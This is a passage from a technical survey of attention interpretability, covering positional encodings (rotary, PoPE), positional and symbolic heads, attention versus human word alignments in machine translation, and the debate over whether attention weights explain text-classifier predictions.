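The same position vectors help explain why models fail on texts longer than those they trained on. Beyond 2,048 tokens, most of the TinyLlama versions got much worse, and their position vectors no longer resembled any from within that range. In the two versions that stayed stable, the position vectors also stayed similar. Dong and colleagues extended the usable length of the model without position codes by replacing position vectors in critical layers with interpolated ones, without more training. This supports a causal role for the vectors.

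This mechanism depends on the mask that hides later tokens. It could work in the decoder of a translation model, but not in the encoder, where the first token can attend to the whole sentence.

### How the amount of data changes the best solution

Fixed position patterns helped Raganato and colleagues most when training data were scarce. Cui and colleagues provide a possible explanation with their solvable attention layer, whose best solution uses position when data are scarce and content when data are plentiful. Its inputs are sentences of $L$ random vectors with $d$ entries each, written as the rows of a matrix $x$. The layer learns to imitate a target that mixes the vectors with the weights

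$$T(x)=(1-\omega)\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{d}\,xQ_\star Q_\star^\top x^\top\right)+\omega A$$

The first term is semantic. It depends on how far each token points along a hidden direction $Q_\star$, regardless of the token's position. The second is positional, because the matrix $A$ is the same for every sentence. The target uses only content when $\omega$ is 0 and only position when $\omega$ is 1. The main example has two tokens and an $\omega$ of 0.3, and $A$ gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other.

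The layer that learns this target also receives a position code for each token, in a matrix $p$. It computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{d}(x+p)QQ^\top(x+p)^\top\right)(x+p)$$

and can adjust only the direction $Q$. If $Q$ lines up with the position codes, the scores depend partly on position. If it lines up with $Q_\star$, they depend on content. The position codes come ready-made, but the layer has to estimate $Q_\star$ from its training examples.

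The accuracy of the model's estimate of the hidden direction depends on the number of training sentences per dimension, $\alpha=n/d$. For example, 1,500 sentences in 1,000 dimensions give $\alpha=1.5$. The positional solution has the lower training loss until $\alpha$ passes a threshold $\alpha_c$, when there are enough examples to estimate the hidden direction well and the semantic solution's loss becomes lower. A larger $\omega$ raises the threshold because it makes the semantic part of the target weaker and harder to detect.

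In the limit where $n$ and $d$ both grow without bound, the best $Q$ switches abruptly at the threshold from overlapping only with the position codes to overlapping only with $Q_\star$. Cui and colleagues checked the predictions with 1,000 dimensions and found good agreement, but they started training close to the solution being tested. From random starting points, training could end at either solution or get stuck elsewhere. Starting near the semantic solution also requires knowing $Q_\star$, which is unknown in real training.

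They also compared the layer with a purely positional model, which multiplies the sentence by one learned matrix $W$. For two tokens, $W$ has only four entries, however many dimensions the vectors have. In the same limit, $W$ becomes the average of the target's weights over all sentences, which is the average heatmap. In the main example, the positional model had a lower test error than the attention layer below $\alpha_c$. The attention layer had the lower error only above a second threshold, which was never lower than $\alpha_c$.

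The flexibility of attention can therefore be a disadvantage when data are scarce. Part of even the positional solution varies with the tokens without following the target, which may be why it does worse than fixed weights. This fits the low-resource results of Raganato and colleagues, but only loosely, since their models had many layers and learned from real sentences.

The theory leaves out much of what makes translation difficult. Its tokens are independent random vectors, so they have no grammar or typical word order. The main analysis uses one head, one layer and two tokens, with no learned values, and the queries and keys share a single direction. In cross-attention, the queries would also depend on what the decoder has already produced, and the model would have to learn from the training data how the two languages correspond.

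### Rotary encodings and the meaning of position

Many recent language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, use rotary encoding instead of adding position codes to the word vectors. Rotary encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, their positions affect the result only through the distance between them.

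Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, rewrote the score in terms of the arrows' lengths and angles. For a query at position $s$ and a key at position $t$, it is

$$a_{st}=\sum_c \mu_{q,c}\,\mu_{k,c}\cos\left((t-s)\theta_c+\phi_{k,c}-\phi_{q,c}\right)$$

where $c$ numbers the pairs, $\mu$ is the length of an arrow, $\phi$ is its angle before the rotation, and $\theta_c$ is the rotation per position. The lengths and the angles $\phi$ both come from the hidden states, so a token's content can change the distance at which the score peaks.

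Suppose a head has one pair of dimensions, which rotates by 10 degrees per position, and the query's angle is 0. If word A's key has an angle of 0, it scores highest at the query's own position. If word B's key has an angle of 30 degrees, it scores highest three positions earlier, where the rotation cancels that angle. The head's preferred distance therefore depends on the word.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed this interaction in an encoding they call PoPE. Every entry becomes a positive length, and its angle depends only on position, apart from a learned shift $\delta_c$ that is the same for all words:

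$$a_{st}=\sum_c \mu_{q,c}\,\mu_{k,c}\cos\left((t-s)\theta_c+\delta_c\right)$$

One test of PoPE, an alternative to rotary position encoding, requires a model to use content and position together. The model receives a string of letters, a letter from the string and a number such as −3, and must name the letter three places to the left of the given letter. Models with rotary encoding got 11% right on average, and models with PoPE got 95%.

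The gain on ordinary text was much smaller, with perplexity falling from 15.85 to 15.45 at 774 million parameters. It is unclear how much of this gain came from separating content from position. A variant that set negative lengths to zero, instead of using PoPE's smooth function, also kept words from changing the angles, but its perplexity was no better than rotary encoding's at either of the two smaller sizes tested. Part of the benefit must therefore depend on how the model computes the lengths.

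*You Need Better Attention Priors* describes a second kind of entanglement, which involves the lengths.

According to *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026), the strength of the position signal in rotary encoding grows with the lengths of the query and key. To attend strongly to the previous token regardless of its content, a head has to make those vectors long or align them in a particular way. PoPE shares this property because it still multiplies the lengths by the cosine. The paper proposes adding a separate position term to the content score, so that a preference for certain positions remains even when the content match is weak.

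Some models use a simpler compromise called partial rotary encoding, which rotates only some of the entries in the queries and keys (*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, 2025). The other entries contribute a content match that is the same at any distance. The rotated entries still combine content with position, so the two are only partly separated.

### Positional and symbolic heads

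Because rotary encoding acts on the scores, averaging the hidden states can miss much of the influence of position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies heads by what happens to their scores when the earlier tokens change places. A head is positional on a given input if the score at each position stays the same, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. A head can be both only if all the scores are equal, so that moving them changes nothing.

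Urrutia and colleagues applied a graded version of this test to Gemma 2, a decoder-only model with about 2 billion parameters. The prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, then asked about one of them. The researchers swapped parts of the list and checked whether the attention weights stayed in place (positional behaviour) or followed the text (symbolic behaviour). Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and heads in late layers tended to be symbolic. Symbolic behaviour was most common when the answer was at the start of the list and became less common as the answer moved towards the end.

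Heads used slow rotations for symbolic attention, because a match between two words then changes little with distance, and moderately fast rotations for positional attention. At the fastest speeds, some heads spread their weight almost evenly and so scored high on both measures.

To test whether rotation speed causes the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models that could use only a single speed. Models with slow rotations did badly at returning the token at a requested position, and those with fast rotations did badly at finding a matching symbol. Rotation can also be too fast for positional attention. In their construction, if the rotation exceeds $2\pi/n$ per position in a sequence of $n$ tokens, it goes round the circle more than once, and two positions can receive similar scores.

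This use of "positional" is broader than the position-position term of Aitken and colleagues. Suppose a head attends two places back because the current token is the number 2. The head is positional by the test, because its attention doesn't depend on which token is two places back, but the current token still determines where it attends. In the earlier split into nine terms, this would belong mainly to the pairing of decoder input with encoder position.

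In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer decoder-only models with one head per layer on two versions of a task that requires up to four steps. In the number version, each number specifies how far back to go for the next step. In the letter version, each pair of letters specifies the pair to find next. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic.

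The number task needed positional heads to find the answer and symbolic heads to carry it through the remaining layers. The model learned it gradually, first with one step and then with two, three and four, as more positional heads appeared. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, and the model learned to do one to four steps at nearly the same time. On sequences longer than those in training, the model could still solve the letter task at much greater lengths than the number task. Urrutia and colleagues found the same difference in larger pretrained models.

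These results carry over more easily to self-attention in a translation model than to cross-attention. Raganato and colleagues based their fixed patterns on positional heads that researchers had already found in translation encoders, where a head can always attend to the previous token. Cross-attention relates positions in two sentences that may differ in length. If they do, a head that always attended at the same offset would land further from the corresponding word as the sentence went on, even if the two languages had identical word order.

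## Attention compared with human judgement

In translation, cross-attention should put weight on the right source positions for each output word, and anyone who knows both languages can judge where those are. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes how older phrase-based systems generated each target phrase from a single source phrase. The links between phrases therefore recorded how the translation was produced, and judging them meant judging the translation process itself. Neural models do not produce such a record, so researchers have derived word alignments from attention weights and scored them against alignments made by people.

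### Alignment error rate

To compare attention with human word alignments, researchers usually link each target word to the source word with the largest attention weight. Human alignments are made for a particular source sentence and its translation, but the model might translate the source differently. Researchers therefore use forced decoding, feeding the model the human translation word by word instead of its own output.

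Annotators mark the links they are certain of as sure and the debatable ones as possible. Let $A$ be the model's links, $S$ the sure links, and $P$ the sure and possible links together. In the form that Li gives in the 2022 tutorial on word alignment, the alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

A perfect alignment scores 0, and one with no correct links scores 1. Many papers print the rate as a percentage.

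For "the green field" and "le champ vert", annotators might mark "the"–"le", "field"–"champ" and "green"–"vert" as sure, and "field"–"le" as possible because the noun determines the gender of the article. If a model's largest weights link all three French words to "field", one of its links is sure and two are in $P$, so the error rate is 1 − (1 + 2)/(3 + 3), or 0.5. If the model linked "le" to "the" instead, the rate would fall to 1 − (2 + 2)/6, or 0.33.

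The score ignores the size of the largest weight, so 0.34 counts the same as 0.99. The method also gives every target word exactly one link, so it always misses a link when a word has two sure partners and adds a wrong one when the annotators left a word unaligned.

### Nouns, verbs and shifted diagonals

*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared two recurrent models on 508 hand-aligned German-English sentence pairs, which became a standard test set. The first model's attention had an alignment error rate of 0.60. The second model's decoder also received the result of its previous attention step, and its attention had an error rate of 0.37. GIZA++, a statistical program that learns alignments from a large collection of translated sentences, had an error rate of 0.31. The second model also translated these sentences better than the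 first, with 27.2 BLEU against 23.9.

Attention that follows human alignments more closely does not always come with more accurate predictions. On average, 54% of the second model's attention weight fell on the source words that people had aligned with the target word. The figure was 68% for nouns and 49% for verbs, yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. Much of the remaining weight for verbs went to adverbs, punctuation, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects.

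Ghader and Monz conclude that a model needs to attend to these other words to translate a verb. That is plausible, since a verb's form depends on its subject, but they did not test whether translations get worse without this attention. Verbs may instead be easier to predict from the words the decoder has already produced. Because the encoder read the sentence from left to right, its state at a punctuation mark could also contain information about an earlier verb.

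Koehn and Knowles (2017) found a larger mismatch in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* when they compared attention with fast-align, another statistical aligner. For five translation directions, the source word with the most weight matched fast-align's choice 72.5% to 78% of the time, but for German to English it matched only 14.9%. In their example, the whole heatmap was off by one position, although the model translated well. They knew of no intuitive explanation.

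*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) suggests that attention may be off by one position because recurrence or self-attention has passed the relevant information to a neighbouring state. Similarly, in Aitken and colleagues' recurrent model, the state at "twice" came to represent the preceding verb. Attention that is off by one position can therefore retrieve the right word, even though it counts as an error in the alignment score.

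### Six layers, six answers

A Transformer has cross-attention in every decoder layer, so the result depends on which layer researchers use. In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) added up the heads in each layer of a six-layer model and measured the error rates on the German-English test set.

| Decoder layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
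| Alignment error rate (%) | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |

A baseline method linked each target word to the source word most strongly associated with it in the training data, without using the model. It scored 53.0%, slightly better than the model's best layer.

The model still had information about which words correspond. Li and colleagues replaced the vector of one source word at a time with zeros and linked each target word to the source word whose removal most lowered the target word's probability. This reduced the error rate to 42.8%.

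They also removed earlier target words in the same way, to find out whether each prediction depended more on the source or on the translation so far. The source mattered more for about 70% of the target words, and the error rate for these was 33.9%, compared with 65.2% for the rest. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", for example, "a" has no Chinese counterpart and the model predicted it mainly from "is", so any link from "a" to a source word would be misleading.

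Forced decoding also affected the results. Li and colleagues hand-aligned the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences and compared three methods. One trained a small additional model to align the Transformer's hidden states, using fast-align's output as the correct answers.

| Method, Chinese to English | Human translations | Model's own translations |
|---|---|---|
| Removing source words | 41.8% | 20.4% |
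| Additional model trained on fast-align | 38.9% | 29.8% |
| fast-align | 36.6% | 25.2% |

The columns use different target sentences, so they are not directly comparable, but the ranking of the methods changes between them. Removing source words ranks last on human translations and first on the model's own translations. Li and colleagues warn that the method trained on fast-align can give a false picture of the Transformer, because it partly learns to imitate fast-align.

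### The same weights for rival words

Reading attention weights as an explanation of the next word also has a conceptual problem. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the model computes the weights before it chooses that word. If two translations of a sentence begin the same way and then diverge, the weights where they diverge are identical, even when the two next words correspond to different source words.

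In the worked example, the model could continue with "champ" or "vert" after "le". A source word's contribution to each candidate's score is its attention weight multiplied by the dot product of its state with that candidate's readout vector, so the weight alone does not show how much the word favours either candidate.

| Source word | Attention weight | Adds to "champ" | Adds to "vert" |
|---|---|---|---|
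| the | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| green | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| field | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0 |

"Green" adds equally to both words. "Field" adds 1.34 to "champ" and nothing to "vert", but its weight is the same in both cases, so the weights alone cannot explain why "champ" scored higher.

Ding and colleagues instead used saliency, which depends on the output word. They took the gradient of that word's probability with respect to a source word's vector, then took the dot product of the gradient and the vector. They also tried averaging the result over 30 copies of the input with random noise added, because gradients can be very noisy. The table gives error rates on the German-English test set.

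| Method | Convolutional network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5% | 42.8% | 53.4% |
| Saliency | 33.1% | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Saliency, averaged over noisy copies | 27.3% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

GIZA++ scored 21.0% and fast-align 28.4%. Averaging the attention weights over noisy copies made them slightly worse, so the noise alone does not account for the improvement. But Ding and colleagues took the Transformer's attention from its last layer, which was the worst layer in Li and colleagues' model, so a better layer might have narrowed the gap. Ding and colleagues also chose the amount of noise using 30 sentences from this test set.

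Human alignments can differ from influence. In one example, the German word "nur" ("only") strongly lowered the probability of "should". A measure that ignores the sign of the gradient therefore correctly identified "nur" as influential. Annotators would never link the two words, because they link only words that translate each other.

In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) instead added to the model a layer that predicts the next word from the encoder's information alone. They then adjusted the layer's attention weights to favour a given target word. This method scored 26.6% in Ding and colleagues' comparison. However, the improved weights belong to the added layer and do not explain how the original decoder translates.

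### Attention to the end of the sentence

An ordinary decoder can also predict a word from its own earlier output. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) investigated what cross-attention does when this happens. They trained a German-English Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million sentence pairs, and tested it on the same 508 hand-aligned pairs.

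Each decoder step takes one target word as input and produces the next, such as "le" and then "champ". Researchers can compare the step's attention with the alignment of either word. Attention in early layers tends to match the alignment of the input word, and attention in late layers that of the output word. Using the input word avoids Ding and colleagues' objection, because the decoder has already received that word. But the weights then show which source word resembles a word already in the translation, which is weaker evidence about why the model produced the next one.

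When Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the output word, 60.6% of the errors in the best layer were links to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark, compared with 38.7% when they used the input word.

The value vectors explain how attention to these tokens can be useful. The softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose a head gives such a token 0.9 of its weight. The other source words share the remaining 0.1, and the head's output is about a tenth of what it would be if they shared all the weight in the same proportions. The decoder adds the combined output of the heads to its existing state, which carries information about the translation so far, so a head that does this adds little new information from the source at that layer.

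Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a token whose value vector had almost zero length in each of five models trained from different random starting points. This was not always the end-of-sentence token, and in one model it was the final punctuation mark.

They also measured how much the next word depended on the source words and on the earlier target words. They added a little noise to one or the other and recorded how much the next word's probability varied. In a sentence containing "ladies and gentlemen", the earlier target words, especially "ladies", strongly influenced the prediction of "gentlemen". At that step, cross-attention put a large weight on the end tokens and its output vector was short.

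Across the test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words gave more than half their attention to the end tokens, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to do this because they depend more on context. However, the figures for determiners and auxiliary verbs, which are also function words, were only 9.4% and 4.5%, lower than the 24% for nouns.

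### How much of the prediction the weights explain

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in their paper's full title, that attention weights "Largely Explain Model Predictions". A large weight on an end token with a short value vector indicates that the layer is adding little from the source. Such a weight is useful information about the model, but it would count as a mistake in a word alignment.

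The weights are less informative about which source word mattered. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the end tokens and took the largest remaining weight, the error rate for output words fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, but many links still disagreed with the human ones. Cross-attention also cannot identify which earlier target word led to "gentlemen", so the researchers needed a separate saliency measure for that.

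Their explanation of the mechanism also rests on measurements of an unchanged model. They removed the end tokens when extracting alignments, but did not have the model translate without attending to them. Changing the weights during translation would test more directly whether the model needs to limit the source's contribution in this way.

Even the narrower claim needs evidence beyond the heatmap. The English-Tamil study of mBART interpreted heavy attention to the ends of the source sentence as a sign that the model used global context. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model, attention to the end often meant that the model was making little use of the source sentence. Measuring the lengths of mBART's value vectors would help to decide which interpretation fits mBART.

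### Correcting for the length of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had already proposed a way to include the value vectors. For each position, they multiply the attention weight by the vector that the head would add at full weight, and measure the length of the result:

$$\left\|\alpha_{st}\,f(x_t)\right\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ converts it into the form that the layer passes on. A position with a smaller weight can contribute a longer vector. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 gives one of length 0.4.

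The difference was large in BERT, whose heads often put heavy weight on a special token that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from this token tended to be short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors but not smaller weights, so a heatmap of the weights would not show how much the shorter vectors reduced those words' contribution.

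The correction also brings cross-attention closer to human alignments. Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared it with their own methods on the German-English test set.

| Method | Output word | Input word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Vector lengths (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Weights without the end tokens | 39.3% | 23.5% |
| The same, with more influential heads counting more | 38.5% | 22.1% |
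| GIZA++ | 21.0% | 21.0% |

Ignoring the end tokens works slightly better than measuring the vectors, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how those tokens are handled. But ignoring them also discards the information that the model was making little use of the source.

A vector's length is still not the same as its effect on the output. In the worked example, "field" contributes the longest vector but adds nothing to the number for "vert", because its state is at right angles to that word's readout vector. The lengths are also the same for "champ" and "vert", so the correction does not resolve Ding and colleagues' objection.

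In a later analysis of masked language models, Kobayashi and colleagues also included layer normalisation and the residual connection, which carries the existing state past attention. They found that attention's mixing of tokens affected the hidden states less than researchers had assumed.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

GIZA++ had a lower alignment error rate than the attention weights of both models that Ghader and Monz tested and of all three kinds of network that Ding and colleagues tested. Yet GIZA++ uses no information about the neural model whose translation it aligns, so it would produce the same links for a model that reached the same translation by a completely different process. A low alignment error rate therefore shows that the links are plausible to people who know both languages, but it cannot by itself show that an explanation is faithful.

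A faithful explanation can also score badly against human alignments. If a model predicts "gentlemen" mainly from "ladies and", a faithful explanation should point to those earlier output words. The human alignment instead links "gentlemen" to a German word, because annotators match words by meaning, not by how a particular model produced them. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency, because alignments are ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

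Disagreement with people can still be informative. Li and colleagues sorted the words of the German-English reference translations by whether removing source words had linked them to the right source words. Of the wrongly linked words, 40.1% were missing from the model's own translations, compared with 23.8% of the correctly linked ones. Alignment errors may help locate translation errors, although some words could be hard both to align and to translate.

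Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict when a model will be right. Their study used 180 people and a network that identified birds in photographs. One group saw only the network's predictions, and eight others also saw one of eight kinds of explanation. Participants then judged which images the network would get right or wrong. The five kinds of explanation that highlighted parts of the image did not significantly improve these judgements. Explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on changes that would have led to a different answer, did better. Akula and Zhu call the highlighted images "attention", but the highlighting came from gradients and other techniques applied to a network without the attention weights used in translation. The experiment is therefore evidence that convincing-looking heatmaps can fail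 to help their users, but it did not test attention weights.

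## Changing the attention weights of text classifiers

Changing a model's attention weights can show whether the model needed them, which human alignments cannot show. In 2019 three pairs of researchers tried this on text classifiers, which assign a label to a single text. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention largely fails to explain a classifier's predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently reached a similar view. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's tests could not support their conclusion.

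### One weighted sum, one label

In the model at the centre of the dispute, an LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. The attention layer gives each state a weight, and the last layer turns the weighted sum into a probability. With two possible labels, the probability of one of them is

$$\hat y=\sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t z_t\right),\qquad z_t=\theta\cdot h_t+b$$

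where $\theta$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number $z_t$ is the result the model would get if position $t$ had all the weight. There is no decoder, so the model computes its weights only once per text.

Jain and Wallace set two conditions for weights that faithfully explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The texts in their seven two-label tasks ranged from single sentences of film reviews, averaging 19 words, to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. They also tested models on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

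### Agreement with other measures of importance

For the first condition, they compared the weights with two other measures. The gradient shows how much the output responds to a small change in a word's vector, and leave-one-out is the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of words two measures rank in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a value of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

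| Task | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Word-by-word encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
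| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

For the two-label tasks, the figures are for the label coded as 1, such as hockey or diabetes. The last column comes from a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Its much higher correlations suggest, as Jain and Wallace suspected, that the low values elsewhere come from the recurrent encoder. That encoder's state at one word can contain information about all the others.

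Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and the arbitrary ranking of these words could lower the correlation even if the measures agreed on the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this possibility, but replied that such noise should also have lowered the correlations for the simpler encoder and the correlations between gradients and leave-one-out. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

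Wiegreffe and Pinter found this experiment convincing. Neely and colleagues later objected, as Chaszczewicz (2023) reports in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, that agreement between measures is a poor test because it assumes that one of them is nearly ideal. They also found little correlation among a range of such measures. Low agreement alone therefore does not show which measure is wrong. The measures also do not show whether a word counted for or against the label, which requires a separate test of polarity.

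### Shuffled and equal weights

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one position had held most of the weight.

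The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had detected diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction depends on attending to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of these tasks may not need attention. They tested this by training the same model with equal weights on every position. On the two news tasks (the newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey and the articles about world affairs or business), this lowered F1 by less than one point. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a label's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. They dropped both tasks from further tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

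But a model trained with equal weights can adapt to them. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) instead changed the weights after ordinary training. The table compares the losses in F1 points.

| Task | Equal weights during training | Equal weights after training | Shuffled weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Whole film reviews | 2.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
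| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.8 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| World or business news | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Type of anaemia | 3.9 | 21.6 | 22.4 |

The first column comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter. The others come from Tutek and Šnajder, whose models had slightly larger hidden states, so the comparison is approximate. For diabetes, every change to the weights after training reduced F1 to 0, so the model no longer identified any cases correctly.

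A model can learn to classify the baseball and hockey posts almost as well without learned attention, but a model that has learned attention still depends on it. Dropping the task therefore removed a case where the weights did affect the output. The losses also qualify Jain and Wallace's results. Many predictions barely change when the weights do, but the 13-point loss on film reviews means that a considerable number change enough to lower the score.

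### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also searched directly for misleading heatmaps. For each text, they looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that give weight to entirely different positions. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum.

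In the negative review, moving the attention weight from "waste" to "was" could leave the output at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, and that highlighting "waste" is therefore misleading. Texts in which the model had detected diabetes were again an exception because very different weights usually changed the output. Across the tasks, concentrated weights were only slightly harder to replace than evenly spread ones.

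Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that researchers use attention to provide an explanation, which need not be the only one, so finding a second does not show that the first is wrong. They also pointed out that alternatives are easy to find for a two-label classifier, because it reduces the whole text to a single number. The film reviews average 179 words, and new weights for a review of that length only have to sum to 1 and give the same weighted sum of the $z_t$. The weights can therefore vary in 177 dimensions without changing the output.

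How far the attention weights can change depends on the hidden states. For example, suppose the three words "brilliant and moving" have weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, with two sets of invented values for $z_t$.

| Hidden states | $z_t$ for "brilliant", "and", "moving" | Output with original weights | Output with all weight on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contains only its own word | 8, 0, 4 | 0.998 | 0.500 |
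| Each also contains its neighbours | 6, 5, 6 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

With mixed states, shifting all the weight to "and" changes the output by only 0.004. The heatmap then highlights an irrelevant word, but the state at "and" has a high value only because it contains information about "brilliant" and "moving". The two heatmaps therefore highlight different positions, although the outputs may depend on the same words.

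Some alternative weights are even less surprising. One text in the question-answering data contains the word "garden" twice, once as the place John travelled to and once as the place Sandra travelled to. The question is where Sandra is. Jain and Wallace moved the weight from one "garden" to the other, and the output changed by 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that in such examples both positions hold the correct word.

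### From altered weights to an altered model

Their other objection was that the attention layer and the rest of the model learn together. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately from the rest of the model, for one text at a time, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the new weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer.

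Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary without any attempt to change them. On the film-review sentences, the weights changed little between models. On records of patients without diabetes, they varied a lot, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records were less remarkable.

They then trained a whole new model $a$ to give the same outputs as an existing model $b$ with different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

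$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the outputs, which for two labels is the difference in the probability of either label. The second is another measure of how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes them apart. The table gives the results for $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Task | F1, original model | F1, new model | Difference in output | Divergence of weights (maximum 0.69) |
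|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 69.0 | 0.051 | 0.65 |
| Type of anaemia | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.030 | 0.58 |
| Film-review sentences | 83.1 | 81.5 | 0.038 | 0.62 |
| Whole film reviews | 90.2 | 90.5 | 0.022 | 0.62 |

With a smaller $\lambda$, the new diabetes model matched the original's F1 score, but its weights diverged from the original's by only 0.41. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier search had made the weights seem considerably easier to change than they are. They also conceded that most of their own results support the claim that the weights are easy to manipulate. On whole film reviews, training can produce a model that is just as accurate as the original and gives nearly the same outputs, but attends to mostly different positions.

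Tutek and Šnajder found this test hard to interpret. In copying the original model's outputs, the new model also copies its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar weights. A large divergence is also ambiguous, since the new weights may highlight other words that are just as relevant. Using the test to judge faithfulness is a further problem because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, and each model's weights could be faithful to that model.

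### Weights moved to a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a small network that processes each word on its own and combines the results using fixed weights from elsewhere. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews |
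|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the small network | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Original LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| New model trained to differ | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the small network learned itself, so they must contain information about which words matter for the task. This is good evidence against the idea that they are arbitrary. The weights from the model trained to produce different weights did worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks, though not on the hospital records.

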